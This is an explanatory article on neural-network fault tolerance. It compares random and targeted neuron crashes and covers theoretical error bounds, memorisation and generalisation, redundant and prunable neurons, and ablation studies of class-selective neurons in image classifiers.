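| | Equal weights | One heavy weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of five random crashes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
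| Cost of the worst five crashes | 0.05 | 0.232 |
| Crashes the bound guarantees | 5 | 0 |

The two layers have the same random average because each neuron is equally likely to crash. Five crashes therefore remove, on average, five times the mean weight, and the mean weight is 0.01 in both layers. In the second layer, 95% of the random draws miss the heavy neuron and remove a total weight of 0.040. The other 5% include it and remove 0.232, more than four times the budget.

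In a layer like this, where all outputs are 1 and all weights are positive, the difference between the worst and the average cost is

N_fail · (mean of the N_fail largest weights − mean of all weights)

This difference corresponds to the gap between the two curves and measures how unequally importance is spread over the neurons, not how many neurons the layer can lose. A layer of 20 neurons with equal weights of 0.05 has no gap either, but its budget allows one crash, compared with five in the layer of 100.

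A large gap may also be easy to fix. The designer of the second layer could replace the heavy neuron with 25 copies of itself, each with a weight of 0.008. The layer would compute the same function with 124 neurons, and the guarantee would rise from zero crashes to six. Extra neurons raise the guarantee only if they take over some of the heavy neuron's weight, so adding 24 neurons with zero weight would leave the guarantee at zero.

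The simple bound also overstates the harm in the second layer. For five crashes it gives 5 × 0.2 = 1, as if all five neurons had a weight of 0.2, but the harm from the worst five is 0.232. Adding the five largest weights gives the exact figure here. There is no such easy correction with more than one layer.

### What further layers add

In a deep network, an error has to pass through all the later layers before it reaches the output. Let m_l be the number of crashed neurons in layer l, N_l the layer's width, Y_l the largest output of its neurons and w_l the largest weight leading into it. The network has L hidden layers, and K is the steepest slope of the activation function, its Lipschitz coefficient. The worst-case error is then at most

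E = Σ_l m_l · Y_l · K^(L−l) · w_(L+1) · ∏_{j=l+1…L} (N_j − m_j) · w_j

and the network tolerates the crashes if E fits within ε − ε′. The formula follows the error forward. Crashes in layer l change each sum in the next layer by at most m_l · Y_l · w_(l+1). The activation function multiplies that change by at most K, and all the surviving neurons in the layer then pass it on.

Each later layer can therefore multiply the error by K · (N − m) · w. Suppose a network has 100 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.05, a largest output of 1 and ReLU neurons, for which K is 1. A crash in the last hidden layer causes an output error of at most 0.05. For a crash two layers earlier, the limit is 0.05 × 5 × 5 = 1.25. A standard sigmoid has a steepest slope of 1/4, so each layer multiplies the error by at most 1.25, and the limit for the earlier crash falls to 0.078. Adding neurons to each layer raises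 the bound unless the weights shrink in proportion.

The measurements in the previous section left open whether early layers are fragile, and the formula allows either answer. El Mhamdi and colleagues generated random networks with four layers of four neurons, small enough to test every combination of crashes, and varied K. Crashes further from the output did less harm than crashes close to it when K was below 1, and more harm when K was above 1. With ReLU neurons, the error grew as K to the fourth power, as the formula predicts for a network of that depth. With sigmoids, the error levelled off, because a sigmoid's output can't exceed 1 however large the incoming error is.

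### Average failure

El Mhamdi and colleagues then replaced the largest weight by the mean absolute weight, w_av. For one hidden layer, the error averaged over all inputs and all sets of N_fail crashed neurons stays within ε if

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / (Y · w_av)

where Y is the largest output of a neuron. In the 100-neuron example this gives five crashes for both layers. The guarantee covers only the average, so it is consistent with the one draw in twenty that overshoots the budget more than fourfold.

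The extension to several layers puts mean weights into the formula for E. This requires that large weights in one layer don't lead systematically to large weights in the next. For example, suppose the first layer has one neuron that always outputs 1, followed by two ReLU neurons. If the weights into those two are 1 and 0, and their output weights are also 1 and 0, crashing the first neuron changes the output by 1, but the formula with mean weights allows a change of only 0.5. Chains of large weights are one way a neuron could become critical, so the averaged formula may fail in the networks where critical neurons matter most.

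A later paper starts from a failure rate instead of a fixed number of crashes. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, let each neuron crash independently with probability p. They call a network fault-tolerant if the chance that its loss rises by ε or more is at most δ. Their analysis rests on three assumptions:

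- Crashes are rare, with p no higher than about one in a thousand.
- Every layer has at least about a hundred neurons.
- As the layers widen, the network keeps the same internal structure at a finer grain. Neighbouring neurons then compute similar things, and the output responds smoothly to changes in any of them.

Under these assumptions, crashes in one layer change the network's output y by an amount with

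mean ≈ −p · Σ_i h_i · ∂y/∂h_i

variance ≈ p · Σ_i (h_i · ∂y/∂h_i)²

Here h_i is the output of neuron i. Each term is an activation multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. Molchanov and colleagues use the same product as an importance score, but with the gradient of the loss. The mean depends only on the sum of these terms, not on how unequal they are. The variance depends on their squares, so a few large terms can dominate it. The variance is p/n if n neurons contribute equally, but p if one neuron contributes everything, however large the layer is. In the 100-neuron example, the squared weights sum to 0.010 in the equal layer and 0.046 in the unequal one, so the unequal layer has 4.6 times the variance with the same mean. The spread across many random draws can therefore be evidence of critical neurons even without a ranking, and experimenters lose this evidence when they report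 only the average.

The third assumption excludes layers like the second one. If neighbouring neurons are nearly interchangeable, none of them is critical, and the theory can guarantee that random crashes do little harm. This guarantee does not cover a network with a wide gap between the two accuracy curves.

Once the variance is small, El-Mhamdi and colleagues bound the chance of a large error using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. If that chance is below one third, running several copies of the network and taking the median output reduces the chance exponentially with the number of copies. For a digit classifier that had to keep the added loss under 0.009 in all but one case in 100,000, their algorithm gave 20 copies with 500 neurons in the first layer.

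Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that training a wide network in small steps by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, makes it tolerate the removal of neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, removing all but M neurons changes the loss by at most an amount proportional to √(log M / M), regardless of the original number of neurons. The theorem requires the neurons to be chosen without reference to the trained weights, so it doesn't cover the curve for targeted removal. It also scales up the remaining neurons to compensate for the missing ones, which an ordinary crash experiment doesn't do.

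Designers can also build networks to tolerate random failure. Zlokapa (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, shows that a network using error-correcting codes modelled on those in the brain can compute with arbitrarily little error, as long as each neuron's faultiness stays below a sharp threshold. This result also doesn't cover an adversary who picks which neurons fail.

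### Worst-case accuracy between two limits

Let A_worst(f) be the accuracy that remains after the most damaging possible choice of a share f of the neurons. The targeted curve can't lie below A_worst(f), because its ranking picks only one possible set and another might do more damage. The theorem limits the damage from the other side, but it concerns outputs, and one more step turns it into a statement about accuracy. If crashes change each class's output by at most E, they can't overturn a prediction whose class leads the runner-up by more than 2E. With S(f) for the share of test images that the intact network labels correctly with at least that lead,

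S(f) ≤ A_worst(f) ≤ A_targeted(f)

A measured gap is therefore a lower limit on the difference between random and worst-case failure. A wide gap shows that some neurons matter much more than others.

A single ranking of neurons may not find the worst set at every f. Suppose a network can lose either of two duplicate neurons but not both, and losing a third neuron lowers accuracy by two points. The third neuron is the worst single crash, but the duplicates are the worst pair. A ranking that puts the third neuron first cannot also have the duplicates as its top two.

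Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. El Mhamdi and colleagues crashed every combination of up to five neurons in a 48-neuron digit classifier and tested each on 60,000 images. This took about 10^11 runs and two months on one computer, and they estimated that combinations of eight would take more than four months even on a hundred processors. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma, 2020) proves that finding a circuit's vital neurons, those whose deactivation eliminates a given behaviour, is PSPACE-hard. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder, so an efficient method that works for all circuits is unlikely to exist. This holds even for simple threshold neurons with few connections. But the result concerns the hardest circuits, and a particular image classifier may be easier to search.

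The random curve is much easier to estimate. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the average of 100 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.05, whatever the size of the network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved in 2019 that approximating even the average error is NP-hard in general, but their proof relies on networks that multiply their output by an enormous factor, which lets one extremely improbable set of crashes dominate the average. Such a set can't dominate average accuracy, because accuracy never exceeds 1.

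### How loose the bounds are

The lower limit S(f) is usually of little use for deep networks. If every later layer can double an error, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024. In a classifier whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, no lead exceeds 1, so S(f) is zero once E reaches 0.5.

The guarantee is pessimistic partly because it covers every possible input. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the error from the most damaging set of crashes in the small random ReLU networks. On average, the error on the worst input was about a hundred times the error averaged over inputs. A targeted curve averages over test images, so even an exact guarantee for every input would look far too pessimistic beside it.

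The average-case estimate came closer to the measurements. El Mhamdi and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates from 0 to 0.3 and compared the estimate from mean weights with the errors that crashes caused. The measured error stayed below the estimate, with the smallest gap in the network trained without dropout and a much larger one at high dropout rates. With an error limit of 0.15, they conclude from the estimate alone that all the networks trained with dropout can lose three neurons and that the one trained without it cannot. The first claim is sounder than the second, since an upper bound above the limit doesn't prove that the true error exceeds it. The comparison also used the most damaging crashes for each image, whereas the theorem covers only the average over crashes.

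Bounds that multiply weights layer by layer also did poorly in the 2019 experiments, in which El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested networks of about 50 neurons that predicted house prices. The bounds predicted neither the size of the error nor which network was more robust. The gradient formula above and a second estimate, made by crashing each neuron in turn and measuring the effect, both gave meaningful results. The second estimate was always more accurate.

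A loose bound can still be useful for comparing networks. Another test used digit classifiers trained with different amounts of dropout to check how well each estimate recovered the order of the dropout rates. Guessing would put half of all pairs in the wrong order. The formula for the variance, which reflects how unequally importance is spread, got 3.6% of pairs wrong, while the formula for the mean did worst, at 40.8%. The layer-by-layer bound got 24.8% wrong when used for the mean error and 31.7% when used for the variance.

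They also compared large image classifiers on a single image, with 1% of the neurons in every layer crashing. The variance of the error in MobileNet was about 15,000 times that in VGG-16, so a typical error was roughly 120 times as large. This agrees with the single-filter tests of Diviš and Hrúz, in which the related MobileNetV2 was fragile and VGG-16 was not. But MobileNet has about four times as many layers as VGG-16, and a 1% failure rate is ten times the highest rate the theory assumes.

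The algorithm that arrived at 20 copies needed a larger network to prove the required failure rate than to achieve it. The first network it trained already met that rate when El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured it. They had no proof for that network because its neighbouring neurons were not similar enough, so the algorithm smoothed the weights and added neurons until the theory applied.

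## Random failure in memorising networks and in wider networks

The random curve needs no importance score, so a poor ranking can't distort it. It also seems to measure capacity directly, since the more random crashes a network tolerates, the fewer of its neurons it presumably uses. Morcos and colleagues tested this by making some networks memorise their training images, which should take up more capacity. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, widened networks and measured how many neurons the wider versions could do without.

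### Why memorising should take more capacity

A network generalises if it classifies new images well. It can also fit its training set by memorising each image's label, but this doesn't help with new images. Morcos and colleagues argue that memorising takes more capacity. A network that has found the pattern behind the labels can apply one rule to many images, whereas a memorising network has to store something about each image, so its shortest complete description is longer. It should therefore use more of its neurons, which makes a random crash more likely to hit one it needs. The argument assumes that the memorised material takes up more than a negligible part of the network. In an enormous network, even a long list of labels might occupy so few neurons that random crashes would nearly always miss them.

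This works for a single crash, but a curve involves many. Crashing a random 10% of all neurons removes about 10% of the neurons in use, however many those are. Memorising therefore makes a network more fragile only if each prediction comes to depend on more neurons. Suppose an image keeps its label only if k particular neurons all survive. When a share f of the neurons crashes, the chance of that is about

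(1 − f)^k

When a random 10% of neurons fail (f = 10%), a prediction that depends on one neuron (k = 1) has a 90% chance of keeping it, while a prediction that depends on ten (k = 10) has a 35% chance of keeping them all. A steep random curve is therefore better evidence of how many neurons each prediction depends on than of how many the network uses in total.

### Networks trained on shuffled labels

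Morcos and colleagues controlled how much a network had to memorise by shuffling the labels of a chosen fraction of the training images. Each class kept the same number of images, but the shuffled labels were unrelated to what the images showed. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 network, they crashed feature maps in three layers, which had 1,536 maps in total. For each network, they crashed neurons in ten random orders and averaged the results.

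They measured accuracy on the training images, since a network trained on shuffled labels can't be expected to do well on new images. All the curves started near 100%. In all three architectures, the networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster than those with true labels, although the curves weren't always ordered by the fraction of labels shuffled.

Crashing neurons one by one might miss any information stored in combinations of neurons, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all neurons at once, scaled to each neuron's normal variation. Among the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy again fell faster in those trained on shuffled labels.

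The results fit the capacity argument, but they could also arise because the winning class leads the runner-up by less on memorised images. The same damage would then change more predictions even if both networks used equally many neurons. Comparing the leads in the intact networks would help separate the two explanations.

Where only some labels were shuffled, the curve also mixes images with true and false labels, so it doesn't show which predictions failed first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes a method for networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers, which ranks neurons by importance and assigns the high-scoring ones to generalisation and the low-scoring ones to memorising the errors. If image classifiers divide in the same way, random crashes would hit both groups at the same rate, while targeted crashes would start with the neurons that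 generalise.

### Predicting accuracy on new images

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. To test whether the link between memorising and poor tolerance of random failure also holds in ordinary training, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The networks differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The five networks that generalised best tolerated random failure better than the five that generalised worst.

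The 200 networks formed separate clusters, and the area under the random curve jumped between clusters instead of falling smoothly as generalisation got worse. This may mean that training tends to end in one of a few kinds of solution. Within clusters, the area was still somewhat related to generalisation.

Morcos and colleagues also tested 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step). The rank correlation between the area under the curve and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and each time chose the one with the largest area.

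| The chosen combination was | Chosen by area | Chosen blindly |
|---|---|---|
| the best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| in the top 5 | 83% | 10% |
| in the top 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the combinations chosen by area had a test accuracy about one percentage point below that of the best combination available. Choosing by area is therefore a good way to rule out poor settings, but it seldom leads to the best one.

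The area also changed during training. In a digit classifier, it began to drop when training loss and test loss started to diverge, a common sign that a network has begun to memorise. In a CIFAR-10 network, the area's rank correlation with test loss during training was −0.728. Morcos and colleagues suggest that engineers with few labelled images could use the area to decide when to stop training, without setting any images aside for testing.

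### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout resembles random failure because it switches off random neurons during training. Morcos and colleagues expected it to protect a memorising network only up to the fraction of neurons switched off in training. A network with enough capacity can guard against dropout by storing the same information in several neurons, but training does not reward it for making more copies than that fraction requires.

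This protection can weaken quickly as more neurons are turned off. Suppose an image's label depends on 20 pieces of information, and each piece has copies in three neurons, any one of which is enough. With 20% of the neurons off, all three copies of a piece fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the network keeps all 20 pieces about 85% of the time. With 50% off, a piece fails with probability 12.5%, and the network keeps all 20 only 7% of the time.

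The experiment used digit classifiers with 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer and dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Some networks learned the true labels and others learned fully shuffled ones. Random crashes reduced training accuracy very little in either group up to the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that rate, the networks with shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those with true labels stayed much more accurate. The dropout rate made little difference to the networks with true labels, which suggests that most of their tolerance came from the way they had solved the task.

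Dropout does discourage memorising in another way. With shuffled labels, the networks took longer to train and ended with worse solutions at higher dropout rates. Dropout may also change when a network starts to generalise. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports that a dropout rate of only 4% made networks trained on a simple physical model of magnetism generalise sooner.

Batch normalisation had a clearer effect on the random curve. It rescales the values in each feature map to a standard mean and spread over each batch of training images. Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without, then crashed each network's feature maps in ten random orders. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust, possibly because rescaling prevents a few feature maps with very large values from dominating later layers.

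### Later tests of the prediction

The correlation of 0.914 comes from networks that differed only in learning rate and batch size. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) varied other settings in 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They removed individual weights at random instead of neurons, and recorded the smallest share of weights each network could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. They checked whether networks that could lose more weights had a smaller difference between training and test accuracy.

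The figures below are converted from the reported rank correlations. They give the approximate share of network pairs that this measure put in the right order. Guessing would give 50%.

| Settings that differed | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| All settings | 79% |
| Dropout rate only | 81% |
| Depth only | 63% |
| Width only | 54% |
| Data augmentation only | 52% |
| Weight decay only | 52% |

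Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, and weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small. Most of the predictive power came from networks with different dropout rates. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing and also tends to improve generalisation, so tolerance of missing parts and generalisation can rise together without one causing the other. Kuhn and colleagues also tested statistically for a direct causal link and found only weak support.

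A measure based on how far the training images lie from the boundary between two classes did better, putting about 90% of pairs in the right order. This is some evidence that the memorising networks failed early because the class they predicted scored only slightly higher than the next.

Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, followed one small network from memorising to generalising. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later in training. Their network had 256 hidden neurons and learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. It trained on half of the 2,809 possible pairs. At several points in training, they froze the weights, switched off different shares of the neurons at random and measured accuracy on the other half of the pairs.

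After about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), accuracy on new pairs had begun to rise, but switching off even a small share of neurons affected it. By about 1,500 epochs the network had generalised. Accuracy then barely changed when fewer than 20% of the neurons were off, and it didn't fall substantially until half of them were. When 30% of the neurons were switched off at random, results varied most between repeated draws during the transition.

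This partly agrees with Morcos and colleagues. During the first 500 epochs, accuracy on new pairs was close to zero and could hardly fall, so the flat curves from that period don't show how fragile the memorised answers were. Curves for the training pairs would have shown that. The count of inactive neurons might have helped too, but Salah and Yevick describe it inconsistently. In their detailed results, the number falls while the network memorises and rises afterwards, which would fit the view that memorising uses more neurons, but in their summary it falls as the network generalises.

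Less memorising doesn't always improve generalisation either. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) attached extra outputs to networks and trained them to predict random labels, which directly measured the networks' capacity to memorise. When they used this measure to discourage memorising, generalisation improved in some cases and got worse in others, depending on the dataset and the training method. If tolerance of random crashes reflects how little a network memorises, how well it predicts generalisation should also depend on the dataset and the training method.

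Fragility is a bad sign in a finished network, but not during training. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, removed filters at intervals while networks were learning CIFAR-10. Removals that did more immediate harm tended to lead to higher final test accuracy. The correlation between the accuracy left after each removal and final test accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. They attribute this to the removals acting as noise that the network learns to withstand. The benefit disappeared when the damage was too great.

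### Prunable and redundant neurons

Wider networks have more capacity to memorise, yet their test accuracy usually stays level or improves. Casper and colleagues looked for an explanation in neurons that a network doesn't need. They call a neuron prunable if it can crash with little effect on the network's predictions, and redundant if its output is a weighted sum of the outputs of other neurons in the same layer.

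To measure how many neurons are prunable, they crashed random shares of them and counted the test images that kept the class the intact network had predicted, whether or not that class was correct. They then found the largest share that could crash while changing no more than 20% of the predictions, and kept the highest result from three random draws. A tolerance of 20% is generous, and keeping the highest of three results raises the figure a little further. The trends were similar at other tolerances up to 50%.

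The measure of redundancy uses principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of many quantities that account for most of their variation. Casper and colleagues recorded the output of every neuron in a layer over the test images and counted how many combinations were needed to account for 95% of the variation. If 40 combinations are enough for a layer of 100 neurons, 60 of the neurons are redundant. This measure treats a whole feature map as one neuron, whereas in the crash experiments each position in the map counted separately, so the two counts can't be added.

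The measures also describe different aspects of capacity. The network can lose prunable neurons with its present weights. An engineer may have to change the weights on the remaining neurons before safely removing redundant ones, so that the remaining neurons supply the missing sums. Casper and colleagues give a formula for those new weights that requires no further training.

### What extra width adds

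Casper and colleagues tested networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their standard width. For each measure, they computed a gain, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant neurons grows when the width doubles. A gain of 2 means that the share of these neurons stays constant. They also show that untrained networks should have a gain of 2 on average, so a higher gain has to come from training.

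The gain was above 2 in every case except redundancy in Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and prunability in ResNet56 trained on random labels. In the ImageNet networks, the number of prunable neurons grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant neurons grew about as fast as the network. Some layers gained more than others, with no consistent relation to depth.

A network can use some of its extra width even when the gain is above 2. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, 100 of them prunable, and doubling its width raises the prunable number to 250. The gain is 2.5, but the number of other neurons has also risen, from 900 to 1,750. Casper and colleagues found the same pattern in every network, with the other neurons increasing by less than a factor of 2. The number of neurons a network requires therefore grows with its width.

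The initial weights influenced which kind of surplus developed. Casper and colleagues trained sets of AlexNets that differed only in the rule that set the spread of their initial weights. In one set, wider networks tolerated random crashes much better, and their neurons' outputs became only slightly more correlated. In another, tolerance improved far less, but the outputs became much more correlated. Test accuracy held up in both sets, so networks can be made wider without losing accuracy or becoming much more tolerant of random failure.

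Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on these trends. Changing the learning rate and batch size together had no visible effect, but it hardly changed accuracy either. The networks therefore differed little in generalisation, so their similar random curves need not contradict the results from the 192 networks of Morcos and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues also trained networks on random labels. Every network of standard width or wider fitted at least 99% of the labels, and the number of redundant neurons still more than doubled with each doubling of width. A growing surplus of neurons therefore does not prove that a network has learned a general rule. This result doesn't conflict with the shuffled-label experiments, which compared networks of the same width. The prunability figures for Casper and colleagues' random-label networks are also hard to interpret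 because they were measured on test images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which memorise the same random labels still give substantially different answers on new images, so the figures show how stable largely arbitrary predictions are.

### Idle neurons and duplicates

A network can tolerate random crashes because many of its neurons are idle or because many duplicate one another, and the random curve may look the same in both cases. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons compute the same weighted sum. The first has 50 working neurons with output weights of 0.02 and 50 idle neurons with output weights of zero. The second has 50 pairs of duplicates, and every neuron has an output weight of 0.01. If every neuron outputs 1 for an image, the sum is 1 in both layers before any crashes. Crashes reduce it as follows.

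| Neurons that crash | Loss with idle neurons | Loss with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at random, on average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The 10 most important | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The 50 least important | 0 | 0.50 |

The two layers have the same average under random failure, but the standard deviation between draws is 0.03 in the layer with idle neurons and zero in the other. The other two orders of failure distinguish the layers clearly. Either layer could be cut to 50 neurons without changing what it computes. An engineer would only have to delete the idle neurons in the first layer, but in the second would have to delete one neuron from each pair and double the weight of the other.

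Duplicates don't always protect a network. Casper and colleagues describe a layer in which two identical neurons have large output weights of opposite sign. If the weights are 5 and −4, the pair contributes exactly as much as one neuron with a weight of 1. But losing the first neuron changes the sum by five times the neuron's output, and losing the second changes it by four times that output. Half the neurons in such a layer are redundant, yet none is prunable. A neuron with a unique output, on the other hand, is prunable if later layers don't use that output.

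*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) reports strong evidence of duplication in trained image classifiers. The researchers kept a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to keep training accuracy near 100%. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, about 200 of 1,024 were enough.

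That result alone would also be consistent with idle neurons. But Doimo and colleagues could also reconstruct the whole layer's outputs almost perfectly from weighted sums of the neurons in one such group, with small, independent errors. Test accuracy also kept improving as they made the groups larger, which would not have happened if the added neurons were idle. Beyond the minimum size, making a group four times as large roughly halved its remaining excess error on new images, as averaging independent measurements does. Judged by training accuracy, about 80% of that layer in the CIFAR-10 network was spare capacity, but those neurons still improved its accuracy on new images.

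These near-copies appeared only when the network was wide enough to fit its training set without errors and was trained until it did. Even a wide network did not develop them without weight decay. Casper and colleagues report a modest effect of weight decay. The difference may come from the measures used, because a neuron can be a weighted sum of many others without any group of neurons being a copy of the whole layer.

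On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 to 8,192 neurons, four times the standard number. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and even a random half of the widened layer's neurons could not reproduce the information in the full layer.

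## Whether neurons selective for a class are the critical ones

To tell idle neurons from duplicates, an experimenter has to remove neurons in ranked order. One way to rank them is by how selectively they respond to a single class. Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective neurons matter no more than others, even though a network would seem to need its horse neuron to recognise horses. Later experiments showed the same for accuracy averaged over all classes, but not for accuracy on single classes.

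### Selectivity and information

Morcos and colleagues compute a neuron's average output for each class and combine the averages into a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the highest of the class averages and μ_−max is the average over all the other classes. For a feature map, they first average the output over all positions. A neuron that averages 6 for horses and 2 for everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The class lists of Ruospo and colleagues rank neurons by average output, but the index ignores the overall size of the output, so a neuron that averages 0.006 for horses and 0.002 for the rest also scores 0.5.

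A neuron that responds to several classes scores low on this index even if it helps to tell them apart. Mutual information gives credit for that:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

T is the neuron's output, Y is the class of the image, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the output, which equals how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the class. For neurons with ReLU, Amjad and colleagues recorded only whether the neuron was active or silent, because finer distinctions hardly changed their results. They also defined a measure of selectivity based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This measure compares the distribution of the neuron's outputs on each class with the distribution on all images and takes the largest divergence.

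The three scores can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a neuron always outputs 1 for some classes and 0 for the others.

| The neuron is active for | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one class | 1.00 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| nine classes | 0.06 | 0.47 | 3.32 |

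Mutual information is highest for a neuron that splits the classes in half. KL selectivity gives the same high score to a neuron that is silent for only one class and a neuron that is active for only one class, while the index puts them at opposite ends of the scale.

### Removing selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each neuron's selectivity. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. In CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less harm. In an ImageNet network, removing selective and unselective feature maps did similar harm. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor.

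Differences between layers can't fully explain the negative correlation. Mixing layers could produce one, because selectivity rises with depth and damage to early layers impaired these networks more. But Morcos and colleagues also calculated the relationship within each layer. The early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 networks, and the later layers showed no relationship.

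Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reports that deleting a selective neuron slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective ones significantly reduced it. Networks still did best with both kinds. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports that restoring only the 36 neurons selective for speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, did not improve the reconstruction of the image.

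Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, plotted whole accuracy curves for ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Within each of a ResNet-50's four successive groups of layers, they removed feature maps either at random or starting with the most selective. In the first three groups, random removal did more damage, so the gap was negative. In the last group, removing the most selective maps first did more damage, as one would expect so close to the output.

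A negative gap shows that selectivity is a bad guide to overall importance in those layers, but not that the layers have no critical neurons. Morcos and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the total size of a filter's weights predicts the harm from removing it. In their networks, this size was either unrelated or negatively related to selectivity.

### Overall accuracy and class accuracy

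Selective neurons are less likely to rank as critical when the measure is overall accuracy. A ReLU neuron with a selectivity index of exactly 1 outputs zero for every image outside its class, so crashing it cannot change any of those predictions. With C equally common classes, crashing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/C, a limit that does not apply to unselective neurons. The limit is 10 percentage points for CIFAR-10 but only 0.1 points for ImageNet.

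In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and removed one feature map at a time. One map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another map, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

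For more than half of the maps in that layer, removing the map lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy always fell by less than one point. Each removal also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, which offset part of the loss in the average.

Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective maps caused smaller losses of overall accuracy, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues, but larger losses for the class each map affected most. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity scores of maps from three networks correctly identified the worst-affected class for 38% of the maps in two other networks, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

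Groups of neurons showed the same specialisation. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever map reduced that class's accuracy most. Five removals lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random maps made a negligible difference. The gap is very wide partly because they chose the maps for the damage their removal caused. If they chose and tested the maps on the same images, some of the loss is also due to chance.

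*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result in a general-purpose audio model, where switching off class-specific neurons affected the corresponding musical genres more than switching off random neurons did.

### The rotated-direction control

Almost any disturbance will look bad if it is judged by the worst result among 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed to show that removing a neuron concentrates the damage more than another disturbance of the same layer would, so they compared neurons with random directions.

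The outputs of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, h. This list is a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. The control has three steps.

1. Rotate the space at random, which gives n new axes. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons' outputs.
2. Set one of the new coordinates to zero.
3. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run as usual.

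If r is the removed direction, with length 1, the layer's outputs change from h to

h − (r · h) r

Crashing a neuron is the special case in which r points along that neuron's axis. Rotating and then rotating back without step 2 changes nothing, so any loss of accuracy comes from removing the direction. The comparison is also fair in size, because for any given h, the squared changes from removing each axis in turn add up to the squared length of h, whether the axes are neurons or rotated directions.

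For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and for a bedroom the first, which detects beds, outputs 4 and the second outputs 0. Crashing the bed neuron leaves (0, 0). Removing the direction halfway between the two axes instead leaves (2, −2), which preserves half of the bed neuron's output. In a layer of 256 neurons where only one is active, removing a random direction takes away on average only 1/256 of that neuron's signal.

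In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a neuron hurt the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Information about particular classes is therefore more concentrated in individual neurons than in random mixtures of them. Removing a neuron also reduced overall accuracy more than removing a random direction did, but the difference was so small that Zhou and colleagues had to magnify the graph's scale to show it.

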